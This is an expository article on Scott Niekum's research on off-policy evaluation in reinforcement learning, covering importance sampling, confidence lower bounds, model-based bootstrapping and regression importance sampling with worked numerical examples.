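# Scott Niekum's work on off-policy evaluation with confidence bounds

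## How to predict a policy's performance without running it

Off-policy evaluation predicts how well a decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions made by a different rule. It is part of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards how to make a series of decisions. It matters most where a trial run could do harm. A poor controller on a factory robot may slow production. It may also damage the robot or hurt people nearby, as Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) point out in *Bootstrapping with Models*. A poor insulin-dosing rule can put a patient in hospital. Simulators help with some of this, and Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025) mention in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* the ones that developers already use for diabetes management. But human bodies and minds are hard to simulate accurately, as Jiang and Xie (2025) note in *Offline Reinforcement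 Learning in Large State Spaces*, and often the only trustworthy evidence is a log of past decisions.

Scott Niekum is a computer scientist who works on robot learning and AI safety. With Josiah Hanna, Peter Stone, Yash Chandak, Philip Thomas and others, he has worked on making off-policy estimates more accurate and on bounding their error. He finished a doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2013 and taught at the University of Texas at Austin from August 2015 to August 2022. He then returned to UMass Amherst, where he is now a professor and directs the Safe, Confident, and Aligned Learning + Robotics Lab (SCALAR).

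In the insulin case, each decision involves a state (say, a glucose reading and the time since the last meal) and an action (a dose), followed by a reward, which is high if glucose stays in a healthy range. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the ordered sequence of states, actions and rewards from one patient's recorded day. The horizon, L, is the number of decisions in a trajectory, and the return is the sum of its rewards, sometimes with later rewards discounted. The behavior policy, π_b, is the one that produced the recorded data. The evaluation policy, π_e, is the untried one, and the goal is to predict V(π_e), the average return it would produce over infinitely many trajectories.

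### Reweighting the log

Importance sampling estimates the performance of π_e from trajectories logged under π_b. It weights each trajectory's return by how likely the trajectory is under π_e relative to π_b, so a trajectory that π_e would produce three times as often as π_b counts three times. An unweighted average of the returns would estimate the performance of π_b instead.

To find the right multiplier, write out the probability of a whole trajectory h under a policy π:

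p(h) = d(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_L|s_L)

Here d is the probability of the starting state and P is the environment's dynamics, the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For a human body nobody knows P. But d and P do not depend on the policy, so when one divides the probability of h under π_e by its probability under π_b, every one of those factors cancels. What remains is the importance weight:

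ρ = π_e(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁) × … × π_e(a_L|s_L)/π_b(a_L|s_L)

Only the action probabilities remain in the weight. Those of π_e come from the new policy itself, and those of π_b come from the log, if it includes them. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each return by its weight and averages over the n trajectories. The result is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many possible logs, because each logged trajectory is h with probability p_b(h), and multiplying this by the weight p_e(h)/p_b(h) gives p_e(h), the probability of h under π_e. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) is the usual reference for this estimator in reinforcement learning.

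All of this requires π_b to support π_e, meaning that π_b gives positive probability to every action that π_e does in each state. If a clinic always gives the same dose in a given state, its data contain no evidence about other doses there, and reweighting cannot supply it. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed that if returns cannot be negative, missing support makes the estimate too low on average, never too high.

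### What a long horizon costs

Suppose there are two actions. π_b picks each with probability 0.5, and π_e picks the first with probability 0.9. Each step then contributes a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 when the log shows the first action and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 when it shows the second. Over ten independent steps the weights look like this:

| Times the first action occurs | Importance weight | Share of trajectories under π_b | Share under π_e |
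|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 357 | 0.1% | 34.9% |
| 9 | 39.7 | 1.0% | 38.7% |
| 8 | 4.4 | 4.4% | 19.4% |
| 7 or fewer | 0.49 or less | 94.5% | 7.0% |

About 93% of the trajectories π_e would produce are of kinds that make up only 5.5% of the data. The trajectory with the largest importance weight appears once in 1,024 recordings and has a weight of 357.

A step's weight has mean 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1, and its mean square is 0.5 × 3.24 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 1.64. The steps are independent, so the mean squared weight of a ten-step trajectory is 1.64¹⁰, about 141, and the variance is about 140. Even if every return were exactly 1, an estimate from 1,000 trajectories would have a standard deviation of 0.37. Reducing that to 0.1 would take about 14,000 trajectories, or about two million if each had twenty steps. Each extra step multiplies the mean squared weight by 1.64, and researchers call this exponential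 growth the curse of horizon.

This growth in variance can also be hard to see in logged data, so the measured variance can look low when the estimate of the policy's performance is least reliable. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, computed the exact variance of the weights for a small simulated problem about home visits to families. It was 2.8 at four decisions, 256 at sixteen and 5.8 billion at sixty-four. But the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower for sixty-four decisions than for thirty-two, because the trajectories that account for most of the variance were too rare to appear in the sample.

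The variance does not have to grow exponentially. If no single step's ratio exceeds 1 + 1/L in a trajectory of L steps, the weight of the whole trajectory stays below 2.72, however large L is. In the ten-step example, though, that would limit π_e to picking the first action with probability at most 0.55, so it would barely differ from the policy that collected the data. The difficulty is also partly artificial. Jiang and Xie consider a world with one state that never changes, where 1,000 ten-step trajectories provide 10,000 trials of two actions, which is plenty. Importance sampling can't take advantage of this because it treats each sequence of ten actions as a separate case. Methods that use the state can avoid the exponential growth, but they must assume that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

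### Three variants

Weighted importance sampling divides the weighted sum of returns by the sum of the weights rather than by n, the number of trajectories. This lowers the variance but introduces bias. With one trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, which estimates V(π_b). As data accumulate, the estimate moves towards V(π_e).

Per-decision importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the step ratios up to that reward. Later actions cannot affect an earlier reward, so leaving out their ratios keeps the estimate unbiased and usually reduces its variance.

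The doubly robust estimator starts with a learned prediction of the return and uses importance weights only to correct the prediction's errors, so the weights multiply small numbers when the predictions are good. Bad predictions increase variance but do not cause bias, provided the weights are correct and the predictor is learned from separate data. Jiang and Li (2015) extended the estimator from single decisions to sequences in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. Thomas and Brunskill later combined it with weighted importance sampling in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*.

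How much these methods help depends on the problem. In Rawat's home-visit simulation, with 2,000 trajectories of sixteen decisions each, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 1.56 for ordinary importance sampling, 0.60 for the per-decision version, 0.46 for a step-by-step weighted version and 0.37 for the doubly robust estimator. Fitting a model of the environment and computing the return inside it, without weights, gave a lower error of 0.11, but the simulation had only five states and the fitted model could be exactly right. In a second test, with 500 trajectories and a deliberately wrong model, the model-only estimate was 0.38 too high on average, and more data would not have fixed this. The doubly robust estimate had no detectable bias with the same wrong model, but its typical error was larger, at 0.78 compared with 0.41 for the model-only estimate.

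### From an estimate to a lower bound

Suppose the current policy earns 0.60 and its replacement is estimated to earn 0.70. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.37, as in the ten-step example, the comparison is close to worthless, but the estimate alone doesn't show this. A confidence lower bound accounts for the uncertainty. It is computed from the data and exceeds V(π_e) with probability at most δ, the failure rate. If an operator sets δ to 0.05 and deploys only when the bound is above 0.60, a single test will let through a worse policy at most one time in twenty. An operator who tests two policies on the same data and deploys whichever passes may be wrong up to twice as often.

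A concentration inequality, a theorem limiting how far an average of n independent values can plausibly stray from its expectation, can give such a bound. The best known is Hoeffding's, which subtracts b√(ln(1/δ)/2n) from the average, where b is the largest value possible. Importance weights make b very large. In the ten-step example, with returns between 0 and 1, b is 357, so 1,000 trajectories give a deduction of 13.8, even though the expected return cannot exceed 1. Cutting the deduction to 0.1 would take about 19 million trajectories.

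Thomas and colleagues found a way around b, and their method is the starting point for the later work. They pick a threshold c and clip every weighted return at c. Clipping can only lower the expected value, so any lower bound on the clipped average is also a lower bound on V(π_e). The clipped values cannot exceed c, so c takes the place of b. The bound is the clipped average minus two terms:

√(2σ² ln(2/δ)/n) + 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

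where σ² is the sample variance of the clipped values. A low threshold throws away real return and a high one inflates the deduction. The method uses a twentieth of the trajectories to choose c and the rest to compute the bound, because the theorem requires a threshold fixed independently of the data it clips.

They tested this on mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, using 100,000 trajectories of up to twenty decisions. The largest possible weighted return was around 2.5 billion (10^9.4), the largest observed was about 316, and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000. An inequality that also uses the sample variance gave −129,703, and one by Anderson that depends on the largest observed value gave 0.055. The clipped bound was 0.154.

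Their second test shows how much data the method can need. They built a simulator from the records of a large company's website, with twenty choices between two classes of advertisement per visitor and a reward of 1 for each click. The existing policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the new one 0.086, an improvement of about 12%. With two million trajectories, the 95% lower bound reached 0.077, just enough to certify that the new policy was better. With five million, it reached 0.0803. A site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect that much data in a few weeks, but a robotics laboratory or a diabetes clinic cannot.

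The guarantee is finite-sample, meaning that the failure rate is at most δ whether n is fifty or fifty million. It requires independent trajectories, and the new policy must run in the same environment that produced the log. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) acknowledge this in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* and observe that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day because the world changes.

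The bootstrap needs less data to give a useful bound, but its guarantee is weaker. It draws n trajectories from the log at random, with replacement, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The 95% lower bound is the value that 5% of the recomputed estimates fall below. As n grows without limit, the resampled estimates come to vary as estimates from new data would, and the failure rate approaches δ. But no theorem establishes how large n has to be, so at any given n the true rate may exceed δ. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "semi-safe" when its safety depends on a false but reasonable assumption of this kind.

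The bootstrap did better in their own comparison. On artificial data from a skewed distribution, with 20 to 2,000 samples and 100,000 trials, a refined version of it failed close to the intended 5% of the time. The clipped bound never failed, which means it was much lower than it needed to be. But the test distribution was mild, with a standard deviation about 0.7 times its mean, compared with nearly 12 times for the weights in the ten-step example. A log of 100 trajectories from that example has a 91% chance of lacking the one in which the first action occurs all ten times. If the log lacks that trajectory, so does every resample, though π_e would produce it more than a third of the time.

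Niekum's three main contributions came out while he was at Texas, and each addresses a limitation of these tools. With Hanna and colleagues, he sought tighter bounds from small logs by bootstrapping with learned models. In 2019 and 2021, he, Hanna and Stone studied importance sampling with an estimated behavior policy, which replaces π_b's true probabilities in the weights with estimates fitted to the data. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) presents a method designed to bound the whole distribution of returns, where the 2015 method bounds only the average. Chandak, at the University of Massachusetts, led that work.

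## Confidence bounds from bootstrapping with learned models

Bootstrapping an importance sampling estimate needs less data than the clipped bound, but each recomputed estimate still depends mostly on the few trajectories with large weights. Hanna and colleagues kept the bootstrap but changed the estimator. They used the logged data to fit a model of the environment, which estimates how likely each next state is given the current state and action. The model can learn from every recorded transition, including those in trajectories that importance sampling would weight at almost zero.

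### The algorithm and its two versions

As in the earlier bootstrap, Hanna and colleagues resample whole trajectories and re-estimate V(π_e) from each resampled log. With 2,000 resamples and δ = 0.05, their lower bound is the 100th lowest estimate. This works with any off-policy estimator, and their two methods differ only in which estimator they use.

MB-Bootstrap (model-based bootstrap) fits a new model to each resampled log, simulates π_e many times in that model, and averages the returns. In a problem with few states, the model can be a table of frequencies. If a resample contains 20 cases of a certain dose at a certain glucose level, and glucose returns to the healthy range after 13 of them, the model gives that transition a probability of 0.65. Another resample might contain 24 such cases with 12 successes, which gives 0.5. The 2,000 models predict different average returns for π_e,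 and the spread shows how much the prediction depends on which trajectories happened to be in the log.

These predictions vary less than importance sampling estimates because they use no weights, but they can be biased. The model needs some assumption about state-action pairs missing from the log. A pessimistic assumption usually just makes the bound too low. The bias is a bigger problem if the type of model cannot represent the real dynamics, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. The estimates then settle on a wrong value as data accumulate, and the bootstrap can't detect the error because every resample is fitted with the same type of model.

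WDR-Bootstrap (weighted doubly robust bootstrap) is meant for that situation. It starts from a per-decision weighted importance sampling estimate and uses the model only to reduce its variance:

WDR = PDWIS − Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ [ wₜ q̂(sₜ, aₜ) − wₜ₋₁ v̂(sₜ) ]

PDWIS is the importance sampling estimate, γ is the discount factor, and the sums run over trajectories i and steps t. The weight wₜ is the trajectory's importance weight up to step t, divided by the total of all trajectories' weights up to that step. The model supplies q̂, the return it predicts if π_e takes over after action aₜ, and v̂, its prediction before the action. Since v̂ is the average of q̂ over π_e's choices, the bracketed terms average to zero, apart from an effect of normalizing the weights that shrinks with more data, but they do not cancel in a single log. If the recorded actions happened to be better than π_e's average choice,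 q̂ exceeds v̂ and the formula subtracts the predicted gain from that luck. If the model is bad, the formula subtracts the wrong amount, which adds noise, but the estimate still converges to V(π_e). To save computation, Hanna and colleagues fitted one model to the full log and reused it for every resample.

They call both kinds of bound "semi-safe" because, with a finite log, the resampled estimates may not vary the way estimates from new logs would. They defend the method by noting that people consider bootstrapping safe enough for high-risk medical predictions.

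### How far wrong the model can be

Hanna and colleagues also derived a limit on the bias of the model-based estimate V̂(π_e):

|V̂(π_e) − V(π_e)| ≤ 2√2 × L × r_max × √( E[ ρ × log( p_e(H) / p̂_e(H) ) ] )

Here rewards lie between 0 and r_max. The probability of trajectory H is p_e(H) when π_e runs in the real environment and p̂_e(H) when π_e runs in the model. The expectation E is over trajectories from π_b.

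The bias is the sum, over all trajectories, of the return times the difference between p_e and p̂_e, so it cannot exceed the largest possible return, L × r_max, times the total absolute difference. Pinsker's inequality bounds that total in terms of the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p_e/p̂_e) over trajectories from π_e. There are no trajectories from π_e yet, so the derivation averages over trajectories from π_b instead, weighting each by its importance weight ρ. The action probabilities of π_e appear in both p_e and p̂_e and cancel, leaving only the model's errors on the starting state and individual transitions.

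This makes the bound useful as a diagnostic. An analyst can set aside part of the log, measure how well the model predicts it, and give more weight to the transitions that π_e would make more often. A glucose model may be accurate for the doses a clinic usually gives but poor for those a new policy would give more often, and an unweighted test would miss this. However, the weighted test brings back the importance weights and their variance.

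In principle, one could subtract the bound from MB-Bootstrap's result to get a lower bound that allows for model bias. Hanna and colleagues found the bound too loose for that, because it scales with the largest possible return, L × r_max. The bias can never exceed that return, so the bound is informative only if the divergence over a whole trajectory is below 0.125. To guarantee a bias of at most 5% of that return, the divergence would have to be about 0.0003. They also can't compute the divergence exactly, because the true transition probabilities are unknown. In discrete problems they substitute cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error that also includes the environment's own randomness. If that randomness were a single fair coin flip, even a perfect model would have a cross-entropy of 0.69, and the bound would be 2.4 times the largest possible return.

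### Mountain Car and CliffWorld

Hanna and colleagues tested 95% lower bounds on two simulated tasks, using a million runs of π_e to determine the true V(π_e). The first task was a version of mountain car with up to 100 decisions and a reward of −1 per step. π_b chose at random among three actions, and π_e reached the goal in about 35 steps. The model was a table of frequencies in which an action never seen in a state left the car where it was. They repeated the test 400 times for each log size.

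The researchers ran CliffWorld 100 times for each log size. In this task, a point moves between cliffs towards a goal, and falling off a cliff brings a large penalty. Positions, velocities and actions are continuous. Both policies add random noise to the same hand-written controller, and π_b adds more. The dynamics are linear with some noise, so linear regression is the right type of model. They also fitted a deliberately wrong polynomial model, which used squares and cubes of the state variables but left out the variables themselves.

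The comparison methods were skew-corrected bootstraps of four importance sampling estimators. Both tasks have negative returns, which can make importance sampling unsafe. Most weights are near zero, so the estimate tends to be too close to zero, which on these tasks is a better return than π_e can achieve. Early runs gave overconfident bounds, so the researchers rescaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1, where an estimate too close to zero makes the bound too low instead.

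The bounds from MB-Bootstrap and WDR-Bootstrap generally came close to the true value with less data than those from the importance sampling methods. On mountain car the two were about equally tight. Per-decision weighted importance sampling was better on the smallest logs, because the models were made pessimistic by the assumption that unseen actions do nothing, but both new methods gave tighter bounds with more data. The averages used in these comparisons include only bounds below the true value, because bounds that are too high would make a method look tighter, so they have to be read together with the failure rates.

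On mountain car the new methods failed much less often than the permitted 5%. In CliffWorld they failed roughly 5% of the time, but with only 100 trials, five failures are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. With only two trajectories, any of the methods could fail more than 5% of the time. A resample can then contain only the first trajectory twice, the second twice, or one of each, so the bound is roughly the lower of two single-trajectory estimates. If each estimate has an even chance of being too high, both will be too high, and the bound will fail, about a quarter of the time.

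With the inaccurate polynomial model, MB-Bootstrap quickly converged to a bound that was too low, and more data did not help. The model's high weighted training error gives some warning of this. The error happened to be safe, but a model that erred optimistically would have produced a bound above the true value. WDR-Bootstrap with the polynomial model did worse than importance sampling without any model until the log grew larger, so a bad model can increase the data this method needs, even though it cannot change the value the estimate converges to.

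### Which method to use

The authors' advice depends on the data and on how far one can trust the model:

- If safety requires a strict guarantee and there is enough data, use a concentration inequality.
- If the model predicts held-out data well under the weighted test, use MB-Bootstrap.
- If the model's quality is unknown or the environment is hard to model, use WDR-Bootstrap. On a small log its estimate leans towards V(π_b), so the bound can be too high when π_b is the better policy. This does no harm if the only question is whether π_e beats π_b, because the bound should still fall below V(π_b).
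- If the model is known to be poor, bootstrap ordinary or per-decision importance sampling with rescaled returns.
- If π_e is deterministic, use MB-Bootstrap. A trajectory's weight drops to zero as soon as π_b takes an action that π_e would not.
- If π_b is unknown, as when medical records show treatments but not how doctors chose them, MB-Bootstrap may be the only option. (Importance sampling needs π_b's probabilities, which Hanna, Niekum and Stone later estimated from the log.)

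A deterministic π_b is a problem for every method because the log then contains only one action for each state. MB-Bootstrap has low variance but possibly high bias, and WDR-Bootstrap has the reverse, so in their conference talk Hanna and colleagues proposed blending the two as future work.

### Does the failure rate approach δ?

The 2017 paper does not prove that MB-Bootstrap's failure rate approaches δ as the log grows, even when the model is of the right type. Standard theory covers the bootstrap for a simple average, such as an ordinary importance sampling estimate, but the value of a policy inside a fitted model depends on the data in a more complicated way. Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, pointed out this gap and gave the first proof for estimates of this kind. They showed that coverage approaches the intended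 level if rewards are bounded and every state-action pair that π_e can reach has at least some minimum probability in the data. Without that minimum, a pair may be missing from one log and appear once in another. The model then jumps from a default guess to the one observed outcome, but the proof needs estimates that change smoothly with the data. The minimum-probability condition almost never holds when states or actions are continuous.

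The theorem also applies only in the limit of infinite data. On Frozen Lake, a small grid task with slippery ice, Kostrikov and Nachum found that intervals contained the true value far less often than intended when logs had fewer than 50 episodes (trajectories). They got close to the intended coverage by adding two copies of every transition, one with a slightly higher reward and one with a slightly lower one, which widens the intervals. When support is poor, they suggest pulling the model towards a fixed default. The bootstrap then works, but for a biased version of V(π_e). On simulated robot tasks, their model-based intervals diverged without such restraints, and some still missed the true value with them.

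Their proof treats transitions as independent, and their algorithm resamples them one at a time, but real transitions within a trajectory depend on one another. In *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021) showed on a cliff-walking task that resampling single transitions gives badly distorted estimates of the errors, while resampling whole episodes, as the 2017 algorithm does, gives close ones. Their estimator, fitted Q-evaluation, works backwards from the last decision and uses regression to predict the remaining return under π_e. They proved that the distribution of its bootstrap errors converges to that of the true errors if the regression is linear and its features can represent the rewards and the expected later returns exactly. In small discrete problems this estimator matches the value computed from a table of frequencies, so the proof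 nearly covers MB-Bootstrap there, but it does not extend to a wrong model like the polynomial one in CliffWorld. Hao and colleagues also found that coverage was too low with 10 episodes, and recommend more than 50.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that a different method with a similar name is asymptotically valid, in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*. Hanna and colleagues resample real trajectories, fit a model to each resample and simulate π_e in it. Wang and colleagues fit one model to the whole log, simulate π_b in it to generate new logs, and estimate V(π_e) from each. Their method can therefore use fragments of trajectories, unlike episode resampling. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions and requires π_b to support π_e.

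They compared the two approaches on an off-policy cliff-walking task, where a fall costs 50 points and any other step costs 1. These are the results for nominal 95% intervals, from 100 repetitions:

| Trajectories | Coverage, regenerated logs | Average width | Coverage, resampled episodes | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 687 | 93% | 944 |
| 100 | 86% | 96 | 99% | 67 |
| 200 | 88% | 5.6 | 94% | 5.6 |
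| 500 | 95% | 3.5 | 93% | 3.5 |

At 50 trajectories, neither interval is useful. The regeneration interval misses the true value more than a quarter of the time, and the interval from resampling episodes is nearly 19 times as wide as the penalty for a fall. Wang and colleagues conclude that regeneration consistently does better on small off-policy logs. That fits their other test, a two-state problem in which regeneration with 100 trajectories gave an average width of 1.36, compared with 1.53 for resampling, at similar coverage. But it does not fit the table, where resampling episodes had clearly better coverage up to 200 trajectories. Resampling episodes is also more similar to MB-Bootstrap than regeneration is.

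Regeneration has a clearer advantage when the log is one long trajectory, because resampling a single episode always returns the same episode. Su, Banerjee and Klabjan (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap of Controlled Markov Chains*, proved that regeneration remains asymptotically valid in that case, even if π_b is unknown or depends on past events. On RiverSwim, a task with six states, their 95% intervals contained the true value of fixed policies about 92% to 97% of the time once the log had 500 transitions, or ten episodes. Coverage was lowest for states that π_b rarely visited.

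### Adding simulated trajectories

*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) addresses scarce data by adding trajectories from a generative model to the real ones. One of its methods, CP-Gen, is narrower than the bounds above because it covers only how well π_e would do from one particular starting state, such as a given stage of a disease. The other, DR-PPI, estimates the usual V(π_e). It fits the generative model on half the log, simulates π_e, and uses the other half to correct the result. The correction is the average gap between each real trajectory's importance-weighted return and the simulated returns from the same starting state. DR-PPI then repeats the process with the halves swapped. Its interval is asymptotically valid even if the generative model is wrong.

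DR-PPI is similar in idea to WDR-Bootstrap, but it uses a proof instead of the bootstrap to justify its intervals. The reductions in width were modest. In a sepsis simulator, its 95% interval was 1.19 wide, compared with 1.23 for an ordinary doubly robust estimate and 1.48 for bootstrapped importance sampling. On a simulated robot and on hospital records, bootstrapped importance sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than DR-PPI. Pooling real and simulated trajectories without a correction gave much narrower intervals, but they missed the true value in all four domains. DR-PPI's correction prevents these misses, but its importance weights bring back much of the variance that the simulated data might have removed.

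## Importance sampling with an estimated behavior policy

Every importance weight divides by π_b's probability of the logged action. If the log does not include those probabilities, an analyst has to estimate them. Surprisingly, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that even when the probabilities are known, replacing them with frequencies estimated from the same log usually makes the evaluation more accurate. Statisticians had known of this effect in causal inference since the 1980s, and others had found it in problems with a single decision. Hanna and colleagues extended the result to sequences of decisions, where each action also affects later states.

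### Sampling error

In a single decision from the earlier ten-step example, π_b picks each of two actions with probability 0.5, and π_e picks the first with probability 0.9. The first action earns 1 and the second earns 0, so V(π_e) is 0.9. Suppose the first action occurs seven times in a log of ten draws. Ordinary importance sampling gives each occurrence a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the estimate is 7 × 1.8/10 = 1.26, which is more than any policy could earn. Replacing 0.5 with the observed frequency of 0.7 changes the weight to 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 and the estimate to exactly 0.9.

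A weight of 1.8 would be right if the first action made up half the log, but it made up 70%. Hanna and colleagues call the resulting error sampling error. It arises because some actions or trajectories occur in the log more or less often than π_b would produce them on average. Dividing by the observed frequencies removes this error. In the example, the estimate is exact unless the first action never occurs. That happens in one log out of 1,024 and gives an estimate of 0, so the estimator is slightly biased, by about −0.0009. But its mean squared error is 0.0008, compared with 0.081 for ordinary importance sampling.

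The correction is possible because the analyst knows how often π_e would take each action. The true frequencies of rewards and next states are unknown, so their randomness stays in the estimate. Suppose the first action earns 1 only half the time, which makes V(π_e) 0.45, but five of its seven draws in the log earn 1. Using the observed action frequencies then gives an estimate of 0.9 × 5/7 = 0.64. This is closer to the true value than the 0.90 from ordinary importance sampling, but still too high because the action earned 1 more often than expected.

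### Regression importance sampling

Hanna and colleagues call their method regression importance sampling, or RIS(n). Here n is the number of earlier steps that the estimated policy can depend on, and m is the number of trajectories. The analyst first chooses a class of candidate policies and finds the one that makes the logged actions most probable (the maximum-likelihood policy):

π̂ = argmax over π of Σᵢ Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ₋ₙ, aₜ₋ₙ, …, sₜ)

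The sums run over trajectories i and steps t. The analyst then does ordinary importance sampling with π̂ in place of π_b:

RIS(n) = (1/m) Σᵢ gᵢ × Πₜ [ π_e(aₜ|sₜ) / π̂(aₜ | sₜ₋ₙ, aₜ₋ₙ, …, sₜ) ]

where gᵢ is the return of trajectory i. With few states and actions, π̂ can be a table of frequencies. If an action followed a certain history in 6 of 20 cases, its estimated probability is 0.3. With continuous states, π̂ might be a linear model or a neural network. The same π̂ can also replace π_b in weighted, per-decision and doubly robust estimators.

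RIS(0) uses only the current state, as π_b does, while RIS(L − 1) uses the whole trajectory so far. The extra history can help even though π_b ignores it, because a finite log contains patterns that arose by chance. Suppose a log consists of four two-step trajectories, all in a single state, with the actions AA, AA, BA and BB. A makes up five of the eight choices, so RIS(0) gives AA a probability of 0.625² = 0.39, although AA makes up half the log. RIS(1) gives AA the correct share, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, because half the trajectories start with A and all of those repeat it.

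If the environment is deterministic and the log contains every trajectory that π_b can produce, RIS(L − 1) equals V(π_e) exactly. The four-trajectory log does not contain the sequence first-second. If π_e picks the first action with probability 0.9, that sequence accounts for 9% of its trajectories, and RIS(1) leaves out their returns.

RIS(n) is biased for every n. But Hanna and colleagues proved that it is consistent if the class of candidate policies contains π_b, meaning that it converges to V(π_e) as the log grows. The average log-probability of π_b's actions is highest under π_b itself, so π̂ converges to π_b and RIS(n) converges to the ordinary importance sampling estimate. They also proved that the asymptotic variance of RIS(n) (its variance when the log is very large) is no higher than that of ordinary importance sampling. This follows from a general theorem by Henmi, Yoshida and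 Eguchi (2007) about fitting a sampling distribution by maximum likelihood. The theorem applies even though RIS fits only the policy, because the environment's probabilities do not depend on the policy's parameters, so the policy that best fits the actions also best fits whole trajectories.

Neither proof covers small logs. In *Importance Sampling in Reinforcement Learning with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2021) proved a result for finite logs, but only for a simpler estimator that averages over single state-action pairs and uses data from the policy under study. This estimator's variance is never higher than that of a plain average if every action occurs in every state in the log. They also assume that the recorded state includes everything that influenced π_b's choices. If doctors acted on something their records omit, the estimated probabilities may be wrong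 however large the log is.

### Experiments

The first test was Gridworld, a four-by-four grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and up to 100 decisions per trajectory. π_e was a less random version of π_b. Over 100 trials, estimated weights lowered the mean squared error of all five estimators the researchers tried: ordinary, weighted and per-decision importance sampling, and the doubly robust estimator with and without weighting. Estimated weights also helped when π_e and π_b were the same policy, where the usual estimate is the average return. In the 2021 paper, Hanna and colleagues split the error of RIS(0) into bias and variance and found that most of it was variance.

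The improvement depended on estimating the policy from the same log. When the researchers fitted π̂ to a separate set of trajectories, the error was high on small logs and only approached that of ordinary importance sampling as the data grew. When they fitted π̂ to both sets together, the error was also high on small logs but then fell faster than the ordinary estimator's. Only fitting π̂ to the log alone gave an improvement at every size. A second log contains no information about which actions are too common in the first. In the one-decision example, if a second log of ten draws contains the first action four times, the weight becomes 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 and the estimate rises from 1.26 to 1.58. Earlier theoretical work had shown that estimating π_b can increase the variance, but it assumed separate data.

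In a continuous-action task where a point moves towards a goal, estimated weights improved ordinary and per-decision importance sampling over 200 trials but made little difference to weighted importance sampling.

The SinglePath experiment tested longer histories, with five decisions along a line of states. One action always moves forward and earns a reward of 1, while the other moves forward half the time and earns nothing. π_b picks the rewarded action with probability 0.6 and π_e with probability 0.4. Across 200 trials on small and medium logs, only RIS(0) beat ordinary importance sampling, and RIS(3) and RIS(4) were often inaccurate. As the logs grew, the error of all three RIS estimators fell faster than that of ordinary importance sampling. RIS(4) eventually reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻³¹, more than 20 orders of magnitude below that of RIS(3).

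An error that small is effectively computer rounding. It is possible here because the reward depends only on the action and each policy uses the same action probabilities in every state. Random transitions therefore don't affect the return, and the only error comes from sampling the actions. RIS(4) removes all of that error once both actions have followed every history in the log. This takes a lot of data, because 81 histories are possible before the fifth decision and the rarest occur in about one trajectory in 625. In most problems, random transitions and rewards would leave some error even then.

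The last tests used two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, with neural networks as policies. π_b came from an earlier stage of training than π_e. Each of 200 repeats used 400 trajectories to fit π̂ and compute the estimate, and another 80 to check the fit. The network that best predicted the held-out actions had two hidden layers. With that network, RIS had a lower error than ordinary importance sampling on both robots, but the difference on HalfCheetah was not statistically significant.

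The π̂ that best predicted held-out actions also did not give the best estimate of V(π_e). On Hopper, a network with one hidden layer had about 25% lower mean squared error than the one with two. Early in training, π̂ gives the logged actions low probabilities, so the weights are large and the estimate is too high. As the fit improves, the weights shrink and the estimate eventually becomes too low. The estimate must be about right somewhere in between, but the researchers found no way to tell when to stop training.

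In 2021 Hanna and colleagues wrote that their experiments were strong evidence that RIS is always preferable to ordinary importance sampling. That is plausible for RIS(0) when π_b is easy to fit, but SinglePath is a counterexample when histories are long and logs are small.

### Why longer histories help

The 2019 and 2021 papers left open why a longer history reduces error when π_b does not use it. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, explained this by showing that estimated weights have the same effect as adding a doubly robust correction. For a single decision, the two are algebraically identical:

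estimate = average of { Σₐ π_e(a) r̂(a) + [π_e(A)/π̂(A)] × [R − r̂(A)] }

A and R are the logged action and reward, and r̂(a) is the average logged reward for action a. The first term is the prediction and the second is the correction. Since r̂ is an average, the errors for each action sum to zero, so the correction is zero and only the prediction is left. In the earlier example, the prediction is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

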